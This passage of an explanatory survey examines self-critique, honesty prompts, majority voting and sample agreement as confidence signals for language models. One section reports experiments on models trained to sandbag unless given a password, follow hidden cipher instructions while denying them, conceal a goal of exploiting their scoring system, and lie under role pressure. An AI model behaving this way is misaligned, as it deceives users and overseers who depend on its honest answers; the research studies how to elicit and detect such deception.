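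*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) also concludes that reasoning models gain little from added correction and take longer to answer, but its evidence is mixed. It counts DeepSeek-V3, which stayed close to its baseline, as a reasoning model because its developer used R1's reasoning to train it. QwQ-32B, a more typical reasoning model, improved on most of the tests. Each test used only about 100 questions. Self-Refine's largest average gain, from 18.6% to 40.7%, was on GPQA, a science test that normally offers four options per question, so the baseline was below the 25% that guessing would give. Part of that gain may therefore have come from something other than finding errors.

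Recalling a date or a name is more like answering the exam questions than solving the logic puzzle. Review can do little to correct a mistake unless the model recalls the fact differently the second time.

### Prompts against lies: Anthropic's five settings

Withheld knowledge gives prompts a better chance. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025 on models that give false answers to questions they can answer correctly. They used five settings:

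- **Harmful purpose.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers multiple-choice questions after the user implies a plan to do harm. The researchers forced each reply to begin with an opening bracket, because the model would often have refused otherwise.
- **Password.** They trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to solve mathematics problems as well as a stronger model when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker one.
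- **Secret instruction.** They trained the same model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them.
- **Hidden goal.** Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned from invented documents that the system scoring its answers favours certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. Its training taught it to exploit these quirks and to hide that it does so.
- **MASK.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, such as a campaign worker on the phone to a voter.

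Newer models have since replaced both Claude models. Three of the five settings also use models trained specifically to lie or conceal information, and that dishonesty may be easier or harder to undo than dishonesty that arises in ordinary training.

The honesty rate is the share of questions on which the model answers honestly, and the researchers computed it in two ways. In the first two settings, they sampled 20 answers to each question under good conditions (a neutral prompt or one with the password) and kept the questions the model got right at least 75% of the time. The model counts as honest on a question if its accuracy in the bad condition is no more than 20 percentage points lower. For example, if it is right 90% of the time when asked neutrally, it must be right at least 70% of the time under pressure to count as honest.

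In the other three, a Claude model read each reply together with facts the tested model knew, such as the decoded secret instruction, and judged whether the reply was false. For the hidden goal, the judge decided whether the reply revealed the tested model's drive to please its scoring system, so this part measures disclosure more than the truth of a particular claim.

Wang and colleagues then tried a range of prompts. The simplest was a system prompt describing the assistant as completely honest and willing to reveal its intentions. Another set up an "honest-only" mode, with special markers around the reply and a note that text inside them is always honest. They also placed before the question 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered questions about deceptive goals. More unusual prompts had the model write the user's next message, or speak as an author explaining how they write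 the assistant's lines. These prompts resemble a constitution placed in the system prompt. None asked the model to criticise and revise a draft, so the results are not direct evidence about a critique loop.

Averaged over the five settings, the models answered honestly 27% of the time without any intervention and 52% of the time after honesty fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data, the model was instructed to deceive users, for example by playing down faults in a car's brakes, and it learned to admit this. The data was unrelated to the test questions, so it could not have taught the model the missing answers. Adding the honest-only prompt to the fine-tuned model raised the average to 65%. In that comparison, the prompt accounts for 13 points of the 38-point rise and fine-tuning for the other 25. Prompts also helped without fine-tuning. The set of examples was the most effective prompt on its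 own, although it combined less well with fine-tuning.

The results behind these averages vary widely. With fine-tuning and the prompt together, honesty was near or above 80% for harmful purpose, the secret instruction and MASK. The hardest case was the model with the hidden goal, whose honesty rate reached 10% with prompting and 36% with fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how high this rate could go, because they can't be certain how well the model knows its own goal.

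Repeated sampling changes that comparison. The pass@4 rate is the chance that at least one of four independent replies is honest. On the hidden-goal model, four replies with a good honesty prompt did about as well as one reply from the best fine-tuned version. This is less surprising given how much extra tries raise the chance of an honest reply. If each reply had a 10% chance of being honest on every question, at least one of four would be honest in $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%, of cases. An auditor who can check a confession could use a single honest reply, but a majority vote would discard it if the other three gave the same denial.

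### Recognising a lie after telling it

Critique depends on a model's ability to recognise that something it has just written is false. Wang and colleagues quoted models' transcripts back to them and asked them to score, from 1 to 100, how likely each transcript was to contain a false statement. The average AUROC was 0.82, meaning a false reply scored higher than a truthful one 82% of the time. This held even for models trained to lie. Honesty fine-tuning and a prompt raised the AUROC to 0.88. On ordinary requests, most of these classifiers flagged around 5% of replies, some of them correctly, which suggests that a critique step built this way need not disrupt every answer.

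Quoting the exchange as a transcript worked better than asking the model, in the same conversation, whether its last reply was inaccurate. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found the same with two Qwen3 models, whose developers trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. When the prompt presented a reply as another model's work, the censored models classified it almost as accurately as GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. When asked to confess in the same conversation, the larger model wrongly flagged more truthful replies, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

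The original constitutional loop used the weaker arrangement, asking the model to criticise its own last reply. Presenting the draft as somebody else's might produce better critiques, but this is a guess because neither team had the model revise its answer afterwards.

### MASK scores and censored models

Ren and colleagues found that ten prominent models of early 2025 lied in 26.6% to 63.0% of MASK examples, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet lying least and Grok 2 most. No model shown gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of examples. These models are old now, but their rates left a good deal of room for an honesty prompt to help.

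Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised honesty on MASK without changing the prompt or the weights in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. They added a vector associated with honest answers to the model's activations as it ran. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8% to 38.0%, and the method beat both no steering and single-layer steering in six of seven small open models. They chose the settings on a quarter of the benchmark and reported scores on all of it, which may inflate the scores somewhat. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

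Censored models provide a less artificial test than models trained to lie for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues selected 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B was often wrong but sometimes right, and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers could mention. They sampled ten replies to each question and had another model rate them for accuracy and completeness. In the system prompts, they told Qwen3-32B never to lie or withhold facts and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a neutral encyclopedia. Almost every method improved on the baseline, but the system prompt's effect differed considerably between the two models.

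The more effective methods changed the form of the conversation, though no method removed every falsehood. One placed 16 correct question-and-answer pairs before the question. Another dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Both also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores had been below 30 out of 100.

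These gains may not come from asking for honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty also rose notably when the earlier exchanges were random chat unrelated to truthfulness. They suggest that a long context may weaken the model's tendency to refuse or deflect. The user still gets more true facts, but it is hard to claim that the model followed a principle.

For the smaller model, honesty fine-tuning on unrelated topics again worked best. It raised the share of facts stated across ten pooled replies per question from 26% to 73%, drawing on facts that were already in the model.

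### Critique against principles: a small test on sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a natural target for constitutional critique because it often involves agreeing with a claim that the model can recognise as false. One direct test comes from a personal write-up, *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*. In a trial on 50 prompts, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to be sycophantic criticised and revised its own answers against seven principles at inference time. The write-up's main results come from a later experiment, in which a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote the small model's answers and the author trained the small model on the rewrites.

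Half the prompts contained a factual claim, such as a user's guess that lychee flesh is pink. Revision improved four of these 25 answers and made none worse, and the sycophancy rate fell by 44%. The other half asked for feedback on the user's writing or mathematics. Revision improved none of those answers and made two worse.

The author's explanation is that the model can check a factual claim against what it knows but has nothing comparable to check a poem against. The flagging rates partly support this. The model flagged 32% of its answers to factual prompts as sycophantic and 60% of its answers to feedback prompts. A larger model acting as judge found only 12% of the feedback answers sycophantic. A critic that finds fault with most answers will rewrite many that needed no change, as happened with the shoplifting advice in the 2022 work.

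The write-up also reports that the model flagged 85% of violations of the principle of being diplomatically honest, 83% for putting knowledge before the user's preferences and 71% for avoiding flattery, but 10% for avoiding vague answers and 0% for holding a position when the user disagrees. The author interprets the low figures as an inability to detect those kinds of failure. But the percentages are weak evidence, because the judge found only about 12 sycophantic answers in the whole trial, too few to support separate detection rates for seven principles. They probably describe how often the model raised a flag under each principle, whether or not there was a fault. The 0% could also mean that a single exchange gave the model little chance to abandon a position.

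The trial found four improvements and two regressions on one small model deliberately trained to be sycophantic, so it can only suggest a pattern. Its results do agree with the larger studies on where to expect gains. The model had the facts about the lychee but left them out, so review could add them, whereas it could judge the poem only by its own opinion.

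## How self-consistency votes over repeated answers

In a critique loop, the model looks at its answer again. In self-consistency it never sees its other attempts.

### From many reasoning paths to one answer

The procedure of Wang and colleagues has four steps:

1. The prompt shows the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The model answers the question $k$ times at a temperature above zero, with $k = 40$ in the original experiments.
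3. A program extracts the final answer from each reply. For arithmetic, it takes the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. The program returns the answer that occurs most often.

If $a_i$ is the final answer in reply $i$, the program returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 when reply $i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the votes for $a$. The arg max is the answer with the most votes.

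In one published example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B accounted for only the first stop and answered 40. One sampled reply subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

In terms of probability, the chance that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is a sum over every reasoning path $r$ that could lead to it:

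$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Suppose the most likely reasoning path has a probability of 0.2 and ends in 40, while five other paths, each with a probability of 0.1, end in 25. The model's most likely answer is then 25, with a total probability of 0.5, but a procedure that follows only the most likely path returns 40. In practice there are far too many possible paths to list, so the program samples some and counts their answers, which appear roughly in proportion to their total probability.

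When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by how probable the model considered the reply, PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% with a plain vote to 59.9%. Probable replies already turn up more often, so the weights count their probability twice. Adjusting the weights for the length of the reply brought accuracy back to 74.1%, but only because the adjusted weights were nearly equal. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight newer models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none beat the plain vote in any of the 280 combinations.

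In the original experiments, self-consistency produced large gains in mathematics and smaller ones in everyday knowledge. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA-137B, a Google dialogue model, and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3 trained on code. On CommonsenseQA, the same two models gained 5.2 and 2.5 points. Most of the benefit came from varied reasoning. LaMDA reached only 19.2% on GSM8K when it answered greedily under 40 orderings of the worked examples and the most common answer was chosen. These models are now obsolete, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models the gains level off after fewer samples.

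### When a vote helps and when it hurts

The simplest case has two possible answers and independent samples, each with the same probability $p$ of being right. For an odd number of votes $k$, the majority is right with probability

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and five votes, the chance of exactly three right answers is 0.346, of four 0.259 and of five 0.078. These add up to 0.683, so the majority vote is right 68% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, it is right 32% of the time. The table shows the results for more votes.

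| Chance that one sample is right | 5 votes | 11 votes | 21 votes | 41 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 68% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 25% | 17% | 10% |

Voting therefore reduces scattered errors but reinforces systematic ones. If a model usually gives the right date for the opening of the Suez Canal, voting will make its occasional slips rarer, but if it usually gives the same wrong date, voting will eliminate most of its correct answers.

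The two cases can't be told apart from the votes alone. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, defines a model's self-consistency error on a two-answer question as $\min(p, 1-p)$, the chance that a new sample disagrees with the model's own majority answer. This error is 0.4 in both rows of the table. Whether agreement can still serve as a rough confidence score depends on how often models fall into each row, which has to be measured experimentally.

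Most questions have more than two possible answers, which usually helps the vote because the right answer can win without a majority. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, the right answer will win almost every large vote. Wang and colleagues built their method on the hypothesis that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. LaMDA's results on GSM8K fit this well. Its accuracy was 17.1%, and a vote would probably have lowered it if each question had only two possible answers.

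### Errors that the samples share

The gains from voting shrink when samples tend to be wrong together. Repeated samples from one model are independent on any one question, but their errors are correlated across a whole test because the model is more likely to get some questions wrong than others. If the first answer to a question is wrong, the other answers to it are more likely to be wrong too.

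Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions in a two-answer test and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average is 60%, the same as in the top row of the table. A majority vote over five answers is right 99% of the time on the easy half but only 16% on the hard half, which averages to 58%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy slightly, although the simple formula predicted a rise to 68%.

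Correlation gives a way to measure the loss. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the correctness of two samples and $p$ the average accuracy, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out. With independent samples, the variance shrinks towards zero as votes are added. With correlated ones it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent votes:

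$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.375, so the five votes are equivalent to two independent votes. Drawing more samples can never raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.7.

This effective number describes how steady the vote share is, which differs from how often the vote is right. If each vote is more likely right than wrong on every question, adding votes still leads to the right answer, and correlation only slows the process. But *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as votes are added, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which each vote is more likely wrong than right. In the example that share is one half, so a very large vote would be right only 50% of the time.

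Correlated errors also reduce the number of effective votes in panels of different models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten language models acting as judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, compared with roughly 94% predicted for independent judges. Errors in repeated samples from one model are presumably at least as correlated, though neither study measured that.

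In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which answered each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. Compared with a single answer, a vote over 64 answers lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

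Both results can hold because most of the losses are small and a few of the gains are very large. Voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 10 points if the right answer appears in 10% of samples, but can raise it by up to 60 points if the right answer appears in 40% and is still the most common. Bahuguna's headline figures give a one-point loss the same weight as a 40-point loss, so they make voting look more harmful than it was for someone who cares about the total score. They matter more to someone who needs the answer to one hard question and can't tell whether voting will help or hurt on it.

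Reasoning at length before answering also changes how often a model's wrong answers agree. Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, using the same weights for both. He drew eight samples per question and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests.

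This reduced the usefulness of voting less than might be expected. Mistakes that coincide can win a vote, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often. On average, fewer than half the samples were right on 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. The errors that survived a vote were still more likely to look unanimous. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) describes a similar trend with model size. In larger models, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stay about as frequent or increase. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining mistakes may therefore be ones that voting cannot remove.

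### Voting on free text

The original method needs answers that a program can match. A program can easily count two replies that end in 1869 as the same answer, but two paragraphs of advice almost never match word for word, even when they recommend the same thing.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the counting program with one more call to the model. The model receives all the replies in one prompt, with an instruction to select the most consistent one. If the replies are lists of names and no two are identical, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others.

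When the model was asked to pick the most consistent of eight replies, its accuracy came close to that of an ordinary vote on tasks where both methods could be used. PaLM 2-L, a Google model, scored 90.2% on GSM8K this way and 90.4% with the vote. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, an automated judge rated 67.7% of the model's selected answers truthful, compared with 62.1% of its answers from greedy decoding. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 82.5% and 79.8%. With 16 replies, accuracy on GSM8K fell, possibly because the model struggled with the longer prompt or miscounted.

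It's doubtful how well the model identifies the consensus. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, sampled ten replies per question on seven tests and checked whether the chosen reply gave the most common answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the universal method's choice did so 79% of the time, compared with 75% for a random pick. With Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 90% and 86%. Oh and Lee observe that the model sometimes passes over the majority for a more accurate reply. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from the model judging its replies, which is closer to critique than to voting. Chen and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since asking for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one improved summary scores.

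Oh and Lee's alternative compares the replies numerically. After each reply, the program adds six special tokens and the model processes them. The average of their internal representations is an embedding, a list of numbers $z_i$ that stands for the meaning of reply $i$. The program then computes the cosine similarity between every pair,

$$S_{ij} = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\lVert z_i \rVert \, \lVert z_j \rVert}$$

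which is close to 1 for replies that mean nearly the same thing. Each of the $N$ replies gets the score

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(\frac{S_{ij}}{0.5}\right)$$

and the reply with the highest score wins. The exponential gives close matches extra weight, so a reply in the middle of a tight cluster beats one that is vaguely similar to everything. Oh and Lee trained only the six added tokens, by pulling together the embeddings of replies with the same answer and pushing the others apart. The model's own weights stay fixed, but the method needs access to its internals, which rules out most closed commercial models.

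The embeddings are much better at finding the consensus. The chosen reply gave the most common answer 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. On short answers, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.3%, against 72.2% for an ordinary vote and 67.7% for the universal method. Comparing embeddings adds less than 1% to the time needed to generate the replies, while the universal method adds 7% to 18%.

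Finding the consensus more reliably did not always produce more truthful answers. On free-text TruthfulQA, a single reply from Llama-3.3-70B was truthful 48.0% of the time. The universal method raised this to 50.6% and the latent method to 48.8%, or 49.3% in a variant that filters out stray replies. Oh and Lee write that their latent method scores highest for truthfulness, but this holds only for the two smaller models they tested. When most replies repeat a popular misconception, a method that always finds the majority answer will return that misconception.

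### A lie told in most samples wins

All of these results concern accuracy. A vote could also affect honesty, since it changes which statement the user sees.

The arithmetic is the same as before, with lies in place of errors. If the copywriter model from the Suez Canal example gives the customer the false date, 1859, in 60% of its replies and the true date in the rest, a vote of five gives the false date 68% of the time. If it lies in 40% of its replies, the vote gives the false date 32% of the time. Voting therefore reduces lying when the model lies in less than half of its replies and increases it when the model lies in more than half. Pressure to lie is also a shared cause, because the same system prompt precedes every sample, so there is little reason to expect the lies to scatter.

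The result also depends on how the program treats evasive replies. Suppose four of ten replies state 1859, three state 1869 and three avoid giving a date. A program that looks for a year will drop the evasive replies, and the lie, 1859, wins with four of the seven remaining votes. Bahuguna's program dropped samples without a readable answer before the vote. That is reasonable in an exam, but here it discards the replies in which the model avoided stating something false. Extraction can also remove expressions of doubt, so if every reply says "probably 1869", the program may return only "1869".

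None of the voting experiments above put a model under pressure to lie, so these predictions rest on arithmetic, not experimental results. Repeated sampling may be more useful for detecting lies than for preventing them. If the model's replies agree on 1869 under a neutral prompt and on 1859 under the copywriter's, comparing them reveals the lie, as in the test by Ren and colleagues. A vote under the copywriter's prompt alone would show only that the model is consistent.

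### Does voting make the stated reasoning more faithful?

Honesty might also extend to the reasoning that accompanies an answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that reaches an answer first and then writes a justification may give a correct answer with a misleading account of how it got there.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested whether larger votes change this. Four leading models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples each. To score a reply, Mehta asked the same model for the final number alone. The reply counted as faithful if this number differed from the reasoned answer, since the reasoning had apparently changed the result, and as unfaithful if the two matched. The faithfulness score is the share of replies counted as faithful.

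| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness score with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model. On his reading, GPT-5.2 becomes more accurate while its faithfulness barely changes, and Claude Opus 4.5 becomes more faithful but less accurate. He attributes the Claude result to overthinking, in which producing several lines of reasoning leads the model to reconsider answers that were right at first.

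The design makes this explanation hard to accept. The model writes each reply separately, with no information about how many others there are. Mehta also scores every reply, not just those that gave the winning answer, so the average score should be about the same however many replies there are. Voting therefore can't explain Claude's jump from 0.27 to 0.89. A technical fault is more likely. For example, if some requests for an early answer failed or returned something unreadable, each could have counted as a mismatch and raised the score.

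Other figures also suggest measurement problems. A single sample from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 was right only 78% of the time on school mathematics, whereas Oh and Lee measured 92.8% for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Mehta's program may have misread some correct answers or cut off long replies. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible with 100 problems, each marked right or wrong. The reported margins for the single-sample faithfulness scores are about ±0.04, but 100 yes-or-no results would give roughly ±0.09 to ±0.10. With realistic margins, most of the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

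The accuracy results are also uncertain. Of eight comparisons, only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples was statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.031), and it would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Claude's loss could easily be due to chance. Mehta acknowledges that he used one test, one set of problems and a fairly small sample.

Even with clean data, the probe would be a limited measure of faithfulness. It simplifies a test from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at every point to find when the model's answer became fixed. For the model tested, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on simple science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues caution that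 a model can settle on its answer early and still describe its reasoning accurately. For example, a model may get an easy sum right with or without writing out the steps, and Mehta's probe would count those steps as unfaithful. The probe would also count a reply as faithful if muddled reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

There is little reason to expect voting to improve faithfulness, because the program counts only final answers, not the reasoning that led to them. Voting could still favour faithful replies if the answers in unfaithful ones happened to vary more. To test this, a researcher would have to draw one set of replies, compare those that won the vote with those that lost, and use a probe that does not count every mismatch as evidence of faithfulness.

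## How well agreement between samples measures confidence

Voting produces both an answer and a count of the samples that gave it. Developers often use this count as a confidence score because it requires no further sampling, answer key, or access to the model's internals. The rationale is that samples will agree when the model has learned the answer and vary when it hasn't. Like the vote itself, the score fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, so its usefulness depends on how common such mistakes are.

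### From votes to a number

In the Suez Canal example, ten samples split 7, 2 and 1 among three dates, which gives an agreement rate of 0.7. That figure ignores how the other three votes fell. Entropy uses the whole split. If $p_i$ is the share of samples that give answer $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 and ten different ones about 2.30, so high entropy means low confidence.

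In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) turn entropy into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of distinct answers and subtracting the result from 1. For the canal, this gives $1 - 0.80/\ln 3$, or 0.27. They also propose the gap between the shares of the two most common answers, here 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The gap is useful when the samples split between two answers, because a 5–5 split has an agreement rate of 0.5 but a gap of 0. The same ten votes give a "confidence" of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.27, depending on the measure. Any of these can rank questions by certainty, but none is a probability of being right until someone has compared it with correct answers.

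The agreement rate is also only an estimate. If the model gives 1869 with a true probability of 0.7, the standard error over ten samples is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 10}$, or about 0.14, so one run could easily give a rate of 0.6 and the next 0.8. Using forty samples would halve the error. With five samples, the rate can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and on a yes-or-no question only the last three are possible. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 would then have the same effect.

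Small samples also tend to overstate agreement, because the program measures support for whichever answer was most common in the sample. If a model answers a yes-or-no question by coin flip, five samples will show an average agreement rate of 0.69, although the true rate is 0.5. Even ten identical answers don't show that a model always gives that answer, since a model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in 35% of runs. Stopping as soon as one answer seems to have won can distort the estimate further.

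### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-text answers are as hard to count for a confidence score as for a vote. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group the answers by meaning first. They aim to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are wrong and change arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

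The procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second language model takes pairs of answers and judges whether each implies the other, given the question. If both do, the answers go into the same cluster.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster $c$ and computes the entropy over clusters,

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

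If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version of semantic entropy uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster instead. This is the entropy of the votes, with answers grouped by meaning rather than exact wording. It worked about as well as the version that uses probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of question sets and models from 2023, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording and 0.698 for P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is true. The clustering can be too strict. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the program put the two answers in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as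 a likely confabulation.

A biography contains many claims, and two samples may cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

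SelfCheckGPT (2023) samples several more responses to the original prompt and checks each sentence of the first response against them, assuming that invented details will not recur. A later framework, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a simple form of this check. It counts how often each word, or a close synonym, appears across all the responses and treats rare words as suspicious. This could catch an invented surname but would probably miss a dropped "not".

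All these methods measure variation between samples, so they miss errors that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address false beliefs learned in training or a model that systematically misleads the user. *Too Consistent to Detect* measured the effect. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that the model repeated in all fifteen samples. The second figure follows almost from the definition, because an error repeated in every sample has an entropy of zero and no correct answer can score lower.

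### Agreement compared with stated confidence and token probabilities

In 2024, agreement looked like the best of the available signals. Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question on nine reasoning datasets and compared Brier scores, where lower is better. For GPT-4, agreement scored 0.119, compared with 0.154 when the model stated its confidence in words and 0.181 when it gave a percentage. For LLaMA-70B, an open model, agreement scored 0.154 and token probabilities 0.252. Even three to five samples improved calibration noticeably. Lyu and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes calibration harder, based partly on Mistral-7B's score of 0.183 before this training and 0.216 after it. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing signals from one model than to comparing different models.

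A long answer can be partly right, which makes a single confidence figure ambiguous. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the figure with a distribution, so that a model might be 60% confident that an answer is fully correct and 40% confident that it is half correct. The paper estimates this distribution either from the answer's similarity to other samples or by having the model grade the answer repeatedly. On one set of factual questions, the similarity estimates correlated with judged quality at 0.47, compared with 0.16 for self-grading. Self-grading did slightly better on open-ended explanations and news summaries, likely because two good summaries can select different details, so disagreement between them is weaker evidence of a mistake.

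The comparison has changed with models that reason at length. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. When they drew several samples, they averaged the confidence stated in those that gave the winning answer. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
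|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Agreement | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Agreement | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Average of both | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Average of both | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two samples did better than using either signal alone over eight. This may be partly because the agreement rate of two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues' claim that agreement never overtakes stated confidence with up to eight samples is true of the averages but not of every task. Agreement was better on law questions throughout, and also on AIME competition problems, although there were only 60 of these.

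They also ran one model, gpt-oss-20b, with short and long reasoning on the same total token budget. Agreement was much less informative when the model reasoned at length. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to coincide. But reasoning may improve stated confidence. Zou, Yao and Khalil (2025), in *Thinking, Faithful and Stable*, cite an earlier study in which reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 settings.

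By contrast, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that agreement worked better. Over 36 combinations of reasoning models and datasets, it had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for token probabilities and 0.635 for stated confidence. But they used 100 samples for agreement and a single reading of stated confidence, and their models were mostly smaller than Del and colleagues', with as few as 0.6 billion parameters. The better signal evidently depends on the model and on how many samples the developer can afford.

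Token probabilities are even less reliable when a model reasons. Althoubi found that a high probability for the final answer in Qwen3-8B predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on. A filter tuned on these probabilities in one mode would therefore tend to keep wrong answers and discard correct ones in the other.

### The July 2026 audit

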